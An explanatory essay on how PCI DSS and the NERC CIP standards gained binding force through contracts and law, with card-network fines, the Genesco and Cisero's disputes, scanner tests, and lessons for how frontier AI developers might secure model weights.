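# How industry-written security standards became binding: PCI DSS, NERC CIP and frontier AI developers

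## How a voluntary security standard becomes binding

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) and the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are security rules that industry bodies wrote and that firms now have to follow. PCI DSS applies to anyone who stores, processes or transmits payment card data, and the CIP standards apply to the companies that run the North American power grid. Payment networks such as Visa and Mastercard impose PCI DSS through contracts, while the CIP standards get their legal force from an act of Congress. Both are relevant to AI security because the companies that train the most capable AI models also have something worth stealing and could, in principle, agree on common rules for guarding it. Whether those rules would be binding depends less on their wording than on the contracts or laws used to enforce them.

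### One rule, three kinds of force

A rule can be as short as "encrypt stored data." Encryption scrambles data so that nobody can read it without the key. A thief who copies an encrypted disk but doesn't get the key gains very little.

The rule might appear in a *standard*, a published text that describes how to do something properly. Trade lawyers define standards as voluntary. The Jean Monnet Program (2025), in teaching material on the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, explains that a firm may choose whether to conform to a standard but must comply with a technical regulation. However, *The ‘Standard’ in the GATT/WTO TBT Agreements*, a journal article on the history of the term, finds the agreement's definition unclear enough to cause regulatory uncertainty. In everyday usage, a text tends to keep the name "standard" even after it becomes compulsory, as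 PCI DSS and the CIP standards both have. But as long as "encrypt stored data" appears only in a voluntary standard, nobody can force a firm to comply, though a firm that ignores it risks a worse theft and perhaps some embarrassment.

A *contract term* is a promise that one party makes to another in return for something. A law firm that hires a company to store its files can include a term requiring the company to encrypt them. If the company fails to do so, the law firm can sue or take its business elsewhere. The term doesn't bind companies that never signed the contract. Governments use contract terms too. The US Defense Department uses one to require its contractors to adopt specific cybersecurity measures, and some small businesses have stayed out of defence work because of the burden, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a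 comparison of American security regimes from the research organisation RAND.

A *regulation* is a rule that a public authority makes under powers from the legislature. It binds everyone in the class it describes, whether or not they agreed to it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has a regulation that contains the encryption rule almost word for word, although its title is *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2002). It applies to financial firms that no other regulator covers, including mortgage brokers, payday lenders, tax preparers and car dealers that lease vehicles for more than 90 days. The paragraph on encryption, *16 CFR 314.4*, requires these firms to encrypt all the customer information they hold or send over outside networks.

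The three-word rule became longer when it was written into law. A firm that finds encryption infeasible may use an effective alternative. For breach reporting, customer information counts as unencrypted if the intruder also accessed the key. The definition of encryption requires methods "consistent with current cryptographic standards", so the regulation gives legal force to technical documents that the FTC did not write. The regulation does not cover a shop that accepts credit cards but issues none of its own, because such a shop does not meet its definition of a financial institution. PCI DSS, which binds the shop by contract, covers the card data on its computers.

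A standard can also lose its legal force without any change to its text. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which set 18 security objectives for plants with dangerous chemicals, were mandatory until the statute behind them expired in 2023. Mitch and colleagues note that the federal agency in charge can no longer enforce them.

### Why firms underinvest in security

Most firms have some incentive of their own to protect their systems, but it is often too weak. In *Economics of Security*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier traces many failures to mismatched incentives, where the people able to protect a system are not the people who suffer when it fails. Anderson and Moore likewise argue in *The Economics of Information Security* that incentives are becoming as important as technical design.

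Suppose a breach would cost a firm $1 million and its customers and neighbours another $9 million, and a $2 million safeguard would certainly prevent it. Buying the safeguard would leave everyone together $8 million better off, but the firm would be $1 million worse off, so it doesn't buy it. Economists call the $9 million an *externality*, a cost that one party's decision imposes on others. Chemical plants are a clear example, since more than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk one.

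Firms that depend on one another face a different problem, because each is tempted to leave the effort to others. The economist Hal Varian's chapter *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) treats the reliability of a shared system as a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to provide it. The severity of the problem depends on whether reliability is determined by the members' total effort, the best effort or the worst. In the last case, known as the *weakest link*, *The Economics of Information Security* points out that adding members makes the system steadily less reliable, and that the member with the least to gain from effort, relative to its cost, sets the level for all. If each of 100 independent members has a 1 percent chance in a given year of a lapse that brings down the system, the chance of a year without one is about 37 percent.

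Power grids have some of this character, because utilities rely on each other's electricity in periods of stress and one careless utility can destabilise the rest. Mitch and colleagues put payment cards in the same group. Competition makes the problem worse. A firm that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not raises its own costs and may do little to make the system safer. This is the best argument for a common rule, even among firms that would all prefer to be secure, because each can spend the money if it trusts that the others must spend it too.

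### The two precedents

PCI DSS is an industry-run standard published by the PCI Security Standards Council, which the card networks founded. Its 12 requirements, grouped under six goals, cover shops, banks and payment processors. Because these businesses handle similar data on similar systems, the standard can go into detail about network access, maps of where card data flow, and the tests that prove a control works. A business that cannot meet a requirement as written may substitute another measure if it can demonstrate that the measure meets the same security objective. The card networks require compliance through their contracts with banks, and those banks require it through their contracts with merchants. No general federal statute requires it.

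The CIP standards come from both industry and government. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which has its origins in the electricity industry, writes them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, approves them and oversees their enforcement under a provision that Congress added to the Federal Power Act in 2005 after a major blackout. The standards require digital and physical protection for the *bulk power system*, meaning the interconnected transmission network and the generation needed to keep it reliable. The term excludes local distribution, such as the wires that run down a residential street.

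### What frontier developers have to guard

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the *model weights*, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored as a file that can take up terabytes, and anyone who copies it can run the model.

RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, explains why a thief would want it. The weights condense everything expensive about a model: the computing power, the data and the research. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words or so. The figures describe models from 2023, but the lopsidedness is the point. A thief skips the large bill and pays only the small one. (The thief also needs the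 model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the weights.)

Theft also lets people use a model without the developer's supervision. When customers use a model through a website or a programming interface, it runs on the developer's machines, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut them off. The NTIA, a telecommunications and information agency within the US Commerce Department, notes that this monitoring becomes harder once users run the weights locally. Guarding weights makes sense only for models whose developers keep them private, because anyone can already get published weights.

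Both arguments for common rules apply here, though not quite as they do for the grid. There is an externality if a stolen model could help someone build a weapon or attack a hospital's computers, because most of the harm would fall on strangers. The weakest-link argument applies because a thief who wants a model of a certain capability, and doesn't mind whose, needs only the worst-protected copy, even though a break-in at one developer does not open the servers of another. The public's protection therefore depends on the least careful developer at that level.

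Mitch and colleagues argue that frontier developers need outside pressure to improve their security. They acknowledge that developers are rich and technically able, have valuable property to protect, and in several cases have published security commitments. But they point out that these commitments have no legal force and differ from company to company, and that former employees have described security giving way to speed. Their argument is persuasive mainly for the most capable attackers. Companies may well have commercial reasons to pay for defences against criminals, but it is much less obvious that those reasons extend to defences against a foreign intelligence service.

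RAND's *security levels*, a five-step scale for protecting weights, are based on that distinction between attackers. Each level is defined by the operation it should be able to stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions, with rough figures for the attacker's resources.

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
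|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100, across several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
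| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND includes insiders in the SL3 row even though a disgruntled researcher has far less than $1 million to spend. Such a person already has a badge and a password, and RAND judged that stopping them takes a similar investment to stopping the row's other attackers. RAND's claims are also weaker at the higher levels. It says a system at SL1 can "likely" stop SL1 attackers, but only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly" claim to stop most SL5 attackers.

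For each level, RAND lists the minimum measures a developer would need, and each level includes the measures from the levels below it. SL1 calls for encrypting the weights on a best-effort basis, and SL2 adds a dedicated system for managing the keys. SL3 restricts how even authorised staff can access the weights, and SL4 adds hardware that caps how fast data can leave. The lists draw on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed fairly well about ordinary attackers but much less about states, so the upper levels are less well supported than the lower ones. RAND also warned that its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a later written standard based on the top level, but it too cannot bind anyone without outside backing.

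The levels also don't cover everything a rival might want. Training techniques are recorded in documents and chat messages, and researchers who know them can reveal them in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had to devise a parallel scale for these techniques.

### The four parts of a compliance regime

A compliance regime is the full set of arrangements that gets firms to follow a written security standard. Mitch and colleagues compared American regimes in areas including nuclear plants, health records, classified information, payment cards and the power grid, and found the same four parts in each.

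*Leadership and institutional capacity* means a government agency, industry group or mixture of the two with the authority, expertise and staff to run the regime. Without enough staff, such a body can do little with its authority. The federal office that enforces health-record privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, falling to 60 at one point, while complaints and incidents rose.

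*Security requirements* are the text itself, and they can be written in several ways. "Encrypt stored data" is prescriptive because it names the measure. An outcome-based version would require that a stolen disk reveal nothing and leave the method to the firm. A risk-informed version would require more of firms with more sensitive data. Prescriptive rules are easier to follow and to check, but they encourage box-ticking and don't suit every case. For example, a rule that every site with dangerous chemicals must have a fence makes little sense for one laboratory on an open university campus. Flexible rules avoid this problem but rely on judgements that someone competent has to review.

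*Compliance verification* means checking whether firms do what the standard requires. Methods range from a signed statement by the firm, through automated scans and incident reports, to on-site inspection. Self-certification has a fairly poor record. The Defense Department let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, but auditors who examined a sample in 2019 found missing multifactor authentication and poor protection of sensitive information. Audits of health care organisations found similar failings after years of reliance on self-assessment.

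*Enforcement mechanisms* are the consequences a firm faces for falling short: a fine, public exposure, or the loss of a licence, certificate or contract. Regulators use the harsher penalties sparingly and usually give a firm time to fix the problem first. Withdrawing a licence, certificate or contract works only if the firm cannot manage without it. A nuclear operator needs its licence to operate, whereas a contractor with plenty of other customers can give up classified work. A *point of control* is something a firm cannot do business without and whose supplier can make security a condition of access. Card acceptance is one for many shops. An industry group without a point of control has to rely on its members' goodwill and their fear of bad publicity.

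Mitch and colleagues report that regimes with a weak part achieve less compliance and leave more gaps. Better compliance does not necessarily mean that fewer attacks succeed, however. They concede that there is too little public data on the security of the firms under these regimes, and that they could draw no firm conclusions about which approaches produce the most robust security. They also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies, and they caution that some features of the older regimes may be left over from political bargaining. They compared only regimes that came into operation, so the four parts describe what working regimes have in common but cannot show why other industries' attempts at binding rules failed before that stage.

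## How card networks bind merchants by contract

Before PCI DSS, a merchant that accepted all the major cards had to follow five sets of security rules. Visa ran the Cardholder Information Security Program, Mastercard ran the Site Data Protection Program, and American Express, Discover and the Japanese network JCB each had their own programmes. The rules overlapped, but a merchant that met one network's requirements still had to meet the others'. In December 2004 the networks agreed on a common standard, PCI DSS version 1.0, and in 2006 they founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain it. Visa and Mastercard kept their old programmes to enforce the new standard.

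The founders also kept control of the council. Its executive committee consists of representatives of the card brands, and the five founders share equally in running it. Merchants, banks and technology companies can join as participating organisations, which lets them comment on drafts and elect a board of advisers. The brands make the decisions, so even a retailer that spends millions on compliance cannot vote on the standard.

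The council has no direct power over that retailer either. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025), which compares the standard with three data protection and security laws, points out that the council has no legal authority. When The Green Sheet, a payments trade publication, asked about a dispute over fines, the council's spokeswoman replied that it "is not in the business of compliance or issuing fines". She explained that the individual card brands handle both through banks.

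### The chain of contracts

A card payment involves two banks. The *issuer* gave the customer the card. The *acquirer* processes card payments for the merchant and answers to the network for how the merchant behaves. Both banks are members of the network and have agreed to follow its operating rules. The merchant has signed nothing with Visa or Mastercard. Its contract is with the acquirer, or with a processor, a company that handles the transactions alongside the bank. (American Express has traditionally dealt with many merchants directly, which makes its chain a link shorter.)

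The first link is therefore between the network and the acquirer. In a *Memorandum* on a lawsuit described below, federal judge Haynes reproduced the relevant parts of Visa's 2010 rules. Each American member had to comply with PCI DSS and "ensure that its Merchants and Agents comply". The acquirer also had to ensure that a merchant immediately reported any suspected theft of card data, and that Visa or an outside reviewer could inspect the merchant's security at the acquirer's expense. Visa could fine the acquirer if it found the merchant deficient.

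The arrangement has changed little since. Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026) still requires everyone who handles card data to comply with the whole standard. Mastercard makes acquirers responsible for building and maintaining a compliance programme. It doesn't require its two smallest classes of merchant to prove their compliance, but acquirers must show that they have a way to find and manage the risk among these merchants. Mastercard therefore doesn't have to deal directly with a vast number of small shops, because their banks already do.

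The second link is the merchant's agreement with its acquirer. Cannon and McCormack, in *The Currency of Progress*, an attack on the system by a lawyer and a payments consultant who take the merchants' side, went through the standard terms that Wells Fargo was using in about 2009. Four clauses did the work:

- The merchant agreed to comply with all the networks' rules, although it had negotiated none of them.
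- The bank or the networks could impose fines if the merchant broke the data security requirements.
- The merchant promised to *indemnify* the bank, meaning to cover its liabilities, including anything the bank owed a network or an issuer because of what the merchant did.
- The bank could deduct those sums from the merchant's settlement account, into which it paid the merchant's card takings.

The last clause matters most in practice because the acquirer already holds the merchant's money. A creditor normally has to send a bill and, if the debtor refuses to pay, go to court. The acquirer can simply deduct what it says it is owed, and a merchant that disputes the deduction has to sue to get the money back.

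The third link is between the merchant and its service providers, such as the company that hosts its checkout page or the call centre that takes its telephone orders. Visa's 2010 rules required acquirers to ensure that these companies met the same security requirements and that merchants told Visa about them. McDermott's *Steer clear of fines*, a law firm's guide to the current version of the standard, advises merchants to investigate a provider before hiring it, write compliance into the contract and obtain a formal attestation. Merchants still have duties of their own after outsourcing. Even a shop that never handles card numbers has to complete a yearly security questionnaire.

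No law obliges a shop to accept the acquirer's terms, but a shop that declines them has no acquirer and cannot take cards. Credit and debit cards account for 57 percent of retail transactions, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco figure cited by Park and Hastings. Cannon and McCormack see no practical alternative to accepting Visa and Mastercard. Changing acquirers may not help a merchant in trouble, because Mastercard runs a shared list, MATCH, of merchants that acquirers have dropped, and non-compliance with PCI DSS is one of the grounds for listing.

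Acquirers have a financial reason not to carry out this threat, because they earn money from their merchants and will lose them to a more relaxed bank if they expel them over paperwork. Park and Hastings argue that this commercial tie makes severe punishment difficult, and that a merchant and its bank can both know about a violation and keep taking cards while paying only a small penalty. They recommend an independent body to monitor compliance. The chain of contracts gives the networks enormous reach at low cost, but it relies on acquirers to police merchants they want to keep as customers.

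### Fines and loss recovery

There are two kinds of charge under PCI DSS, though people in the industry tend to call both fines. A *non-compliance fine* punishes a breach of the rules, and a network can impose one even if nothing has been stolen. *Loss recovery* follows a theft. The network works out what the theft cost the issuers, collects part of that amount from the acquirer and pays it to the issuers. The acquirer usually has a contractual right to recover either charge from the merchant.

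The usual figure for fines is $5,000 to $100,000 a month. Park and Hastings take it from industry sources, since the council publishes no schedule, and it is hard to say how often anyone pays the higher amount. The networks' own schedules were not always secret. Cannon and McCormack found one in Visa's American rules, which allowed up to $50,000 for a first violation within 12 months, up to $100,000 for a second and any amount Visa chose after that. A Mastercard manual from July 2009 set maximums that depended on the merchant's size, from $10,000 to $25,000 for a first violation in a calendar year and from $80,000 to $200,000 for a fourth. The smallest merchants appeared to be exempt. These charges were per violation, not per month. Both networks' public rulebooks still have a section on such assessments, although Visa acknowledges leaving some security details out of its public edition.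 The acquirer and the merchant settle between themselves how much the merchant is then charged.

The procedure for recovering losses is more elaborate. Visa's 2010 rules, as Haynes reproduced them, contained one scheme for American issuers and a similar one for issuers abroad. The American scheme covered counterfeiting, in which thieves copy the data from a card's magnetic stripe onto a blank card. It applied when a theft exposed at least 10,000 account numbers and there had been a violation of Visa's security rules, such as a failure to comply with PCI DSS that could have let someone steal the full contents of the stripe. From July 2010, the total due to issuers also had to be at least $100,000.

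Visa then used reported losses from the months around the theft to estimate how much counterfeit fraud the issuers would have suffered anyway, and counted only the excess. If counterfeit fraud on the cards would normally have been $1 million but reached $4 million, the issuers could recover part of the extra $3 million, plus part of their operating expenses if they had enrolled for that. Visa charged the acquirer through its ordinary billing system, distributed the money the following month and took an administrative fee from each issuer it reimbursed.

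Under the "could have" wording, Visa had to show only that there was a violation and that it might have let the thieves in, not that it did. The acquirer could appeal, but the merchant could not. The appeal went to Visa, which charged a fee and whose decision was final.

Recovery can far exceed any published fine. According to Cannon and McCormack, Mastercard's 2009 manual exposed acquirers to claims of $25 for each card that an issuer had to replace, or $2.5 million for 100,000 cards, excluding fraud losses. After thieves stole card numbers from the retailer Target's tills in 2013, Target agreed to pay Visa issuers up to $67 million, as the law firm Mintz reported in *Target to Settle Data Breach Claims of Visa Card Issuers* (2015). An earlier $19 million deal with Mastercard had collapsed because it didn't get the required approval from issuers representing 90 percent of the affected cards.

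### Genesco against Visa

The case of Genesco, a Tennessee retailer that at the time owned the Journeys shoe shops and the Lids hat shops, shows the whole chain at work, including the sums involved. This account relies mainly on Haynes's *Amended Memorandum* (2014), a ruling about which documents the two sides had to hand over. Haynes cautioned that its background section did not amount to findings of fact.

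Intruders entered Genesco's network through an outside vendor's account. In December 2009 they installed software on the four machines that sent card data from the shops to Genesco's two acquirers, Wells Fargo and Fifth Third, for approval. The software copied the unencrypted data in transit and stayed in place for almost a year.

The issuers were the first to notice fraud on many cards that had all been used at the same retailer. On 1 June 2010 Visa sent this analysis to Wells Fargo and asked the bank to have Genesco fill in a questionnaire. In November Genesco hired Trustwave, one of the forensic firms that the council approves, which began its inspection at the end of that month. In January 2011 Trustwave reported that Genesco had failed three of the standard's 12 requirements, which covered firewalls, individual user accounts and the monitoring of critical files, and that each failure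 had contributed to the theft.

A Visa employee who reviewed the report that July rejected the firewall finding, noting that the standard recommends but doesn't require separating the machines that handle card data from the rest of a company's network. She agreed with the other two. Visa's rules required only one relevant violation, so her objection didn't change the outcome, and in November 2011 Visa voted to start loss recovery. The people voting relied on summaries that Visa's staff had prepared.

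Visa's charges totaled $13,298,900.16. Only $10,000 of that was fines, $5,000 for each bank, and the rest was loss recovery. eWeek reported that Visa sent the large bills in January 2013 and that the banks passed them on to Genesco, taking $12 million from its account at Wells Fargo and $1.3 million from its account at Fifth Third. Claims by Mastercard and American Express brought the total to about $15.6 million.

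The banks could have appealed to Visa. They asked it for more information and received some of it. In October 2012 they and Genesco decided not to appeal, partly because they considered the process biased in Visa's favour. Genesco sued Visa in March 2013. It had no contract with Visa, so it took over the banks' claims under their contracts and added some of its own under state law. It argued that Visa had no factual basis for the charges. Visa replied that a company claiming full compliance had to open its entire network to examination.

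Genesco and Visa settled in May 2016. Genesco recorded a gain of $9.0 million from the settlement in its accounts for that quarter, about two thirds of what Visa had collected. The sum suggests that Genesco had a serious case, although companies settle for many reasons and the suit ended without a final judgment on the charges. Visa already had the money at the start of 2013, and Genesco spent more than three years, and presumably a good deal on lawyers, getting most of it back.

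Park and Hastings put the maximum PCI DSS penalty at $1.2 million a year (12 months at $100,000) and contrast it with European privacy fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Genesco case shows a weakness in this comparison, because Visa's charges were 11 times the PCI DSS maximum. A merchant deciding how much to spend on security has to consider the full cost of a breach, most of which lies outside the fine schedule.

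### The restaurant's position

Genesco could afford the fight, but Cisero's, an Italian restaurant in Park City, Utah, was less able to. In March 2008 its processor, Elavon, called to report a breach of the restaurant's computer system. The owners told KSL, a Utah broadcaster, that specialists approved by Elavon then carried out two separate reviews and found no evidence of a breach.

The networks also relied on $1.26 million in fraud losses, which they attributed to cards used at the restaurant. American Banker reported in *Merchant Sues Processor and Bank After Alleged Breach* that the owners also heard that investigators had found unencrypted card data stored in their payment terminal, in violation of the standard. Both sides may have been right, because a terminal can hold prohibited data that nobody steals, and a pattern of fraud across customers' cards is statistical evidence that can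 implicate the wrong merchant.

Visa and Mastercard's fines came to about $90,000, according to Finextra's *PCI security standards in the dock*. The acquiring side owed the money, so Elavon and its parent, U.S. Bancorp, sought it from the restaurant, Cisero's. They took $10,000 from its account and then sued, according to American Banker's *Industry Eying Cisero's PCI Suit Against Elavon*. The Green Sheet's *Cisero's amends counterclaim in Elavon case* (2012) reported that they sought more than $82,000 on top of that. In a counterclaim, the restaurant argued that its bank and processor owed it duties beyond those in the merchant agreement. Its owners also questioned whether anyone could deduct money from its account without permission.

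The sums are small next to Genesco's, but they were large enough to threaten a single restaurant's business. The procedure was the same, though the restaurant was a much weaker defendant. The network decides that there was a violation, and the merchant has no standing to object, although it has the strongest reason to. The acquirer can appeal but has little reason to, because it can recover the money from the merchant. *The Green Sheet* reported much the same complaint, that merchants have no direct way to challenge a fine, demand proof or offer evidence that would clear them.

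### How much depends on government

Mitch and colleagues at RAND say that PCI DSS enforcement depends on government-authorised powers. If that were right, an industry without such powers could not copy the system.

The claim is too strong as a description of how the money moves. Visa's right to charge an acquirer comes from its agreement with the acquirer, and the acquirer's right to debit a merchant comes from the merchant agreement. *PCI DSS and Card Brands*, an overview by the law firm Manatt, describes the requirements as unregulated by government. The system was also running before any state wrote part of the standard into law. In Genesco's case, Visa and the banks collected the full amount without going to a court or an agency.

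The claim does hold in a weaker sense, because contracts get their force from the courts, and a court can refuse to enforce one. Cannon and McCormack thought the fines were vulnerable. American courts generally uphold a clause that fixes a reasonable estimate of the loss in advance, known as *liquidated damages*, but not a clause designed to punish. The networks called their charges fines, raised them for repeat offenders and suffered no comparable loss themselves when a merchant broke the rules. Merchants hadn't negotiated the amounts, either. The argument is a good one against fines. It is much weaker against loss recovery, which is meant to compensate issuers for money they lost, and loss recovery was nearly everything that Genesco paid. (Cannon's firm later represented Cisero's.)

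A court can also find that the merchant agreement doesn't cover what the acquirer thought it covered. Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor* describes how First Data, a processor, seized card takings from the retailer Spec's to reimburse itself for network assessments after a data breach. A federal court in Tennessee held that the assessments were consequential damages, an indirect kind of loss for which the contract did not make Spec's liable. The court read a clause about "third-party fees and charges" as covering routine processing costs. It held that First Data had itself broken the contract by taking the money, and the appeals court agreed. The network was no worse off, because First Data still had to bear the assessments, but the poorly drafted merchant agreement did not let First Data pass them on to Spec's.

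Three states put parts of the standard into law, each in a different way. Minnesota was the first, in 2007, and adopted only the rule that no business may keep a card's security code, its PIN or the full contents of its magnetic stripe for more than 48 hours after the bank approves a purchase. The law also lets issuers recover their costs from a business that breaks this rule and then suffers a breach. This was new because issuers have no contract with the business and otherwise depend on the network to collect for them.

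A 2009 Nevada law, in force from January 2010, requires businesses that accept payment cards to follow the whole of the current version of PCI DSS. When the council revises the standard, the legal duty changes without a vote in the legislature. In return, a business that complied with the standard is not liable for damages from a breach unless gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused the breach.

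Washington's 2010 law, as McDermott summarises it, requires large retailers and processors to reimburse financial institutions after a breach, unless someone had validated their compliance with PCI DSS within the previous year. By contrast, according to a warning on Visa's website quoted by Cannon and McCormack, a merchant could avoid fines only if a forensic investigation later established that it had been fully compliant at the moment of the breach. A merchant with a valid certificate might therefore owe nothing under Washington's law but still lose money through its acquirer.

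Some regulators abroad have gone further than most American states. McDermott lists Saudi Arabia's central bank, which requires its member organisations to comply with PCI DSS, and India's, which directs the firms it regulates to follow payment card standards that include it. Japanese guidelines also refer to the standard. These rules add a regulatory duty to an obligation that most of the firms already had by contract. They may matter most where an acquirer is reluctant to enforce the standard, because the acquirer earns fees from the merchant and the regulator doesn't.

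Government therefore seems to play a modest role in the American system. It supplies courts and ordinary contract law, and a few states later added statutes. Any industry can use the same courts and contract law, but other industries lack a point of control like the card networks.

### Who should pay

Merchants complain that the networks use the standard to shift the cost of fraud onto them. They pay to comply, pay fines and recovery charges after a breach, and pay fees on every card sale. According to Cannon and McCormack, the networks have said that some of those fees go towards detecting fraud, so a merchant could reasonably feel it was paying for the same protection twice. Merchants also object that Visa and Mastercard act as "prosecutor, judge, and jury" under rules that no merchant signed.

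The networks defend their charges after a breach as compensation for money that others have already lost. When thieves make counterfeit cards from stolen data, the issuer generally absorbs the fraud, although it had no control over the merchant's computers. Visa described its charges to Genesco as reimbursement for those losses and the associated expenses. Its rules restored only part of what issuers had lost, and the Mastercard issuers who turned down Target's $19 million evidently thought the offer was too low. Visa also said that it might waive fines after a breach if there was no evidence that the merchant had broken the rules.

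The networks have the better argument on the principle of loss recovery, which makes merchants bear some of the losses that would otherwise fall on others. But that argument doesn't justify the procedure. Making a careless merchant pay for harm is fair only if someone establishes that the merchant was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm, and the body that decides this should not be one whose members receive the money.

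The design of the magnetic stripe also supported the merchants' case. The stripe's data are the same at every purchase, so anyone who copies them can make a working card. Merchants had no part in that design, yet much of PCI DSS required them to guard data that were valuable only because of it. A chip card produces a fresh code for each transaction, which makes copied data far less useful to a counterfeiter.

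In October 2015 the networks pushed American shops and banks to adopt chips without requiring them to. They made the loss from a counterfeit card used in a shop fall on whichever side had failed to support the chip.

| The genuine card had | The shop's terminal could read | Who bore the counterfeit loss |
|---|---|---|
| A magnetic stripe only | Stripes only | Issuer |
| A magnetic stripe only | Chips | Issuer |
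| A chip | Stripes only | Acquirer, and usually the merchant by contract |
| A chip | Chips | Issuer |

Before the change, the issuer generally bore the loss in all four cases. Afterwards, a shop could keep its old terminal if it judged that the fraud would cost less than a replacement, and some shops did. A café selling $4 coffees could reasonably decide differently from an electronics shop.

This method was much simpler to enforce than PCI DSS. Nobody had to inspect the shop, interpret 12 requirements or bring in a forensic firm to work out what had gone wrong. The transaction record showed whether the terminal could read chips, and the loss was the amount of the disputed purchase. But the method works only where losses can be identified one at a time and measured in dollars. The harm from a stolen AI model would not take that form, and no transaction record would connect it to the developer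 that lost the weights.

Even for cards, the shift covered only counterfeits used at physical terminals, and petrol stations had until 2021 to convert their pumps. It did not cover online purchases, where a thief types in a card number and no terminal reads the chip, and fraud moved towards those purchases. Merchants that had paid for new terminals still held card numbers worth stealing, so they had to keep complying with PCI DSS.

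## How PCI DSS compliance is checked, and how certified firms were breached

An acquirer has promised the networks that its merchants follow PCI DSS, but it cannot see inside their computer systems, so it relies on evidence that the merchants either write themselves or buy from firms that the PCI Security Standards Council has approved. The merchant pays at almost every stage. Some companies received certificates shortly before thieves broke into their systems, and at least one received its certificate after thieves had already broken in.

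### Drawing the boundary

The first step is to decide which systems the standard covers. It covers the *cardholder data environment*, meaning the people, machines and processes that store, process or transmit card data, and any systems that connect to that environment or could affect its security. Suppose a hotel keeps card numbers on a booking server and staff rotas on an office computer. If the two share a network, the hotel has to secure both, but it may be able to leave out the office computer if a properly configured firewall separates them.

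Every machine in scope needs patching, monitoring and testing, so separation saves money and gives the merchant a reason to draw the boundary tightly. The merchant draws it first, alone or with a paid consultant, and any system it forgets may escape all the later checks. Merchants often forget systems. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) draws on PCI DSS assessments by the telecoms company's consulting arm. Only 72.3 percent of the organisations in its 2023 sample met the requirement to keep an inventory of the systems in scope, down from 82.9 percent the year before.

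### Questionnaires, assessors and scans

How closely a merchant is checked depends mainly on how many card payments it takes. Each network sets its own levels, but *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) gives thresholds that roughly fit most of them. A merchant with more than 6 million transactions a year is at Level 1 and needs an on-site assessment. Level 2 starts at 1 million, and whether merchants there need an on-site assessment varies. Merchants at Level 3 (20,000 to 1 million) and Level 4 (under 20,000) can assess themselves.

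Merchants that assess their own compliance fill in a multiple-choice questionnaire and send it to the acquirer. Rahaman and colleagues examined the longest of the several merchant versions, which had 340 questions at the time. They classed 271 of these as questions about company policies or application features, which nobody can check from outside. An automated scanner could verify 31 of the other 69, so the acquirer had to take about nine answers in ten on trust. The researchers found no direct legal penalty for lying, although a card network might fine the merchant if a breach later exposed the lie.

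An on-site assessment is more demanding. An *assessor*, formally a Qualified Security Assessor, is a firm that the council has accredited to certify compliance. Its staff examine network settings and software updates, interview employees and write a report. The merchant chooses the assessor and pays its fee, so an assessor that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. (Auditors under the power grid's CIP standards work for the enforcement bodies instead.)

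Merchants with systems connected to the internet must also pay an *approved scanning vendor* to probe those systems remotely every quarter for known weaknesses. To join the approved list, a vendor must pay the council a fee and pass a test. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that scanning vendors, too, might earn more by being less strict, but they think the council can counter this because it controls the list. The council told them that it routinely warns or removes vendors after feedback from their customers. Such feedback is a weak safeguard against leniency, since a merchant that gets an easy pass has little reason to complain.

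The last kind of check happens only after a suspected theft, when the merchant must hire a forensic investigator from an approved list. The incentives differ from those in the other checks because the merchant pays for a report that the card network may then use to impose charges on it, as happened to Genesco.

### What the scanners missed

In 2019, Rahaman and colleagues tested the scanning system by building BuggyCart, a working online shop with 35 planted flaws. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of them from outside, and the shop should have had to fix 26 of those before being certified. The researchers ordered scans as ordinary customers, fixed only what each scanner required and ordered another scan to obtain the certificate. They tried six scanners, four of them on the council's approved list.

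| Scanner | Price | Approved | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because the cheaper service used the more expensive one's equipment, so a merchant could pay six times as much for the same result.

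Some of the misses reflect the limits of the technology. The shop's login pages were open to *SQL injection*, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the site carries them out. All six scanners missed this, although each sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests in search of such flaws, according to the shop's logs. Of four scanners designed for websites in general, one found one of the two injection flaws and the other three found neither.

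Other failures are harder to excuse because the scanners had found the fault. All six detected that the shop's database accepted connections from the internet, which the council's guidelines treat as grounds for automatic failure, but four passed the shop anyway. The experiment couldn't establish why, though one plausible explanation is that the vendors feared annoying customers.

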